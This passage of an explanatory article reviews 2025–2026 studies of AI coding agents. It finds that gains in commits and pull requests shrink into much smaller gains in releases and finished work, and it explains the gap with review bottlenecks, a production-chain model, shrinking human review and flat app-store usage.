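| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

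Commits rise by a total of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added and 180% with all three kinds of tool, but releases rise only about 30%. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates line counts but can't explain the gap between commits and releases.

People often adopt a new tool just as they get busy, which could make any tool look useful. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on developers who took up Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits were 23% higher after the same interval, so a burst of activity might explain a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents, but not most of it. The study also compares developers with others from a year earlier, so it counts anything else that changed in that year as an effect of AI.

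The number of releases is also a crude measure of shipped work. A team that releases every fortnight would show no gain even if each release contained twice as many improvements. The release figures also exclude most developers in the study, who had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted AI.

Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to find out whether the extra software reaches users. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the spring of 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, and a long decline in new apps on Google Play ended. But the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to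 86%.

Apps like these are an unusual sample of engineers' work. Most professional engineers improve existing products or write internal software, and a count of new apps misses both.

### Unlimited code, limited releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra frames are useless without extra wheels. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

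With that elasticity, if AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(w × A⁻³ + (1 − w))^(−1/3)

where w is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

If AI output and human effort have equal weights (w = 1/2), doubling AI output reduces A⁻³ to 0.125. Its average with 1 is 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, a gain of 21%. As A grows, A⁻³ shrinks towards zero, and the result can't go above 1.26. Doubling human effort alone would also add 21%, while doubling both inputs would double total output.

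The weights that best fit the data are 0.75 for the earlier stage and 0.25 for human effort. They more than double the ceiling given by equal weights, which are only an illustration.

| AI output multiplied by | Gain with equal weights | Gain with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 43% |
| 4 | 25% | 56% |
| Any number, however large | 26% | 59% |

These gains apply to one stage, but code passes through five stages between lines of code and releases. Applying the formula at each stage gives an upper limit on releases, which depends on the stage where the unlimited supply starts.

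| What AI supplies without limit | Most that releases can rise |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9% |
| Files | 14% |
| Commits | 20% |
| Pull requests | 32% |
| Projects | 59% |

Autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, raised releases by 10%, so it had already reached the limit for such a tool. By this reckoning, a better model that only writes lines faster would add nothing more to releases. But interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than twice that limit, so they must also have helped with later stages. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, which all rose much more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes lines.

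Another reason the ceilings are probably too low is that the formula holds human effort fixed at every stage, but an engineer who spends less time writing can spend more time reviewing. Demirer and colleagues made this simplification to keep the problem solvable, and they call their estimates suggestive. They also fitted the two numbers to a single tool, GitHub's autocomplete in 2022.

### What companies got from agents

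*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied private companies, where review is more often compulsory, using Jellyfish's records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms up to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security and legal checks can slow purchases, so the study could compare early adopters with later ones.

After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, tasks that a team marks as done once the code is live. These rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Unlike releases, issues don't depend on a fixed schedule. An increase in the size of issues could hide a gain, but a machine-learning estimate of how long each issue should take showed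 no change.

At the same time, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, as we would expect if reviewers limit the gains. Some engineers at these firms probably never used the agents, which lowers all the percentages but doesn't explain the gap between code and finished issues.

Agents raised the amount of work merged at Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that run from a text terminal, when the company rolled them out in January 2026. They predicted how much these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the output of colleagues who never used them. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval from 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain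 was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but this difference could be due to chance.

This fits Chen and Stratton's results better than it may seem, because they also found about 23% more pull requests. The shortfall in their data came between the pull request and the finished issue. Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure finished issues or releases. All three of these researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, as they acknowledge.

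The 24% gain in the Microsoft study also comes from adding a terminal agent, not from upgrading a model. The engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and an agent in their code editors.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests until April 2026, when output per developer reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attributed a rise of about 46% to AI. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

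The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though an official target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
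| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. People apparently could do only a fixed amount of careful reviewing. Because the total number of pull requests tripled while a smaller share got human review, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The company therefore got past the bottleneck largely by reviewing less. This did no obvious harm, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. But many faults never lead to a reversal, and the merge rate is a weaker sign of quality when the check before merging is looser. He et al. don't report whether customers got more from the extra pull requests. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months.

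### Gains after new models

Demirer and colleagues found signs that new models still made a difference in 2025, which suggests that people's time was not the only limit. They studied developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, so everyone in the group had about the same amount of practice when each new model came out. The gain in commits fell from its early peak and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. Developers who started using GitHub's autocomplete in 2022, when its model hardly changed, showed no such rise.

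Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, caused most of the growth. This is good evidence against a plateau in how much code developers produced in 2025. But the data end on 22 December, four weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared, and the comparison covers commits, not releases. Commits could have risen sharply with little effect on releases, as happened with the earlier gains.

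He and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear evidence that AI users pulled further ahead of co-workers who weren't using AI after Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was almost exactly zero, and chance could explain the estimates for the other two. Gains did grow with the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated, which suggests that practice with AI increases them. The test of model releases is weak, though, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after Opus 4.6. It also misses any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as better automated review.

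Models improved while developers were gaining experience, so neither study can separate the two causes cleanly. Both also end before Fable 5 came out.

### Code that needs less review

Supporters of stronger models can reply that a better AI model speeds up review as well as producing more code. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each hour of review would then cover more AI output. If a stronger AI model doubles both the amount of code and the amount a reviewer can check in an hour, output could double instead of rising 21%.

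Better models can reduce review time by writing code that needs fewer corrections. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each reading and half of all pull requests need a second reading, the average is 45 minutes per pull request. A stronger model that halves the share needing a second reading cuts the average to 37.5 minutes, so the reviewer can review 20% more pull requests in the same time. A model whose code never needed correcting would raise the original number by 50%, because the reviewer would still read everything once. Larger gains require people to read faster or skip some of the reading.

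*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged most Claude Code pull requests, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. According to a summary on daily.dev, Microsoft's .NET team merged 535 of the 878 pull requests that Copilot's agent opened in one of its main code repositories over ten months, and found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Better set-up instructions raised the agent's success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so a team may be able to reduce failed attempts substantially without a stronger model.

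Reviewers don't yet seem to check AI code less than human code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time each takes, with 1 taking the most. Running the code or trying it out had an average rank of about 6 for human pull requests and about 5 for AI ones, while writing feedback ranked lower for AI ones. The ranks are relative, so they can't show whether reviewing AI code takes longer overall. They suggest that reading AI code is often not enough, perhaps because it can look right when it isn't. The survey didn't compare strong models with weak ones, so code from the newest models may already need less checking than the reviewers reported.

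Review limits the gains less where developers don't wait for it. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied agents' pull requests in public projects from the first half of 2025. Of those merged, 58% were merged within six minutes, but those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. About two-fifths of the variation in waiting time came from differences between projects. A solo developer and a member of a large team could therefore get very different amounts of finished work from the same better model. The developers in Hua's study mostly merged their own work, so waiting for a colleague is unlikely to explain its result.

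### AI that reviews AI

Models could also do the reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied used AI review on a large scale, and its output per developer doubled without an increase in reversed changes. This is the best evidence that AI review can ease the limit, but the company cut back human review at the same time. We can't tell whether the AI reviewers caught the mistakes that people would have caught or many of those mistakes went into the product unnoticed.

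AI reviewers are often tools that post comments on a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites research in which such tools reduced manual effort but also added comments and did not make reviews quicker. Comments that contained a specific code change were more likely to lead to a change. A model that posts fewer, more precise comments should therefore save more time, but none of this research compares a strong reviewing model with a weak one.

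An AI reviewer can also miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. The .NET team had a similar problem with tests. About two-thirds of the lines its agent added were test code, and some of those tests risked treating wrong behaviour as correct, so a person who saw only that the tests passed would miss the fault.

Many projects are changing how they review code instead of waiting for better models. For *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) collected 50 policies, product announcements and essays, 35 of which mentioned a shortage of review capacity. Fourteen described reviewing by risk, so that people spend their time on the changes most likely to cause harm. Zed, which makes a code editor, built Delta, a tool that lets developers review code inside their conversations with an agent. By mid-September, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta itself that way.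 Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether any of these methods improves review.

Other projects accept less work. The web browser project Ladybird takes code only from its own maintainers, and OpenAI's Codex project takes none from outsiders, on the grounds that writing code "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". Giving outside contributors a stronger model therefore adds nothing to what these projects ship.

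Treude and Baltes also cite figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers. From each customer's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, the median time in review rose 441.5%, and the share of pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%. Faros has a commercial interest in the problem, and other things surely changed between those periods. Reviews held in an agent conversation also leave no trace on the pull request, so some pull requests that appear unreviewed may have been reviewed.

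### Taking over the later steps

Stronger models could also do more of the work after the code is written. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool used later in the process has a larger effect on releases because its gains pass through fewer human steps. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, fit this pattern, since they increased pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. The theory of chained tasks also implies that output can jump when a model becomes reliable enough for people to skip a check between two steps.

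So far, the gains in releases have varied widely by tool. Developers who started using Claude Code raised their releases by 29%, while the estimates for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent were close to zero. Different kinds of developers may have chosen each tool, and the estimates for single tools are imprecise. But the Claude Code result suggests that agents can do more for releases than speed up the writing of lines, which could raise releases by at most 9%.

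Some of the remaining steps in software development take time however good the model is, such as waiting for a security review, a customer's approval or a scheduled release. Kwa's tabletop exercise suggested the same about steps in research. Companies can shorten some of these waits by changing their rules, which would be easier to justify if agents had a record of reliable work.

The flat usage of new apps may be the hardest limit to overcome. Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. If the extra apps are poor, a stronger model could help by testing and polishing them. If the apps are good but people have no more time to discover and use them, better models will add apps to the stores without increasing usage much.
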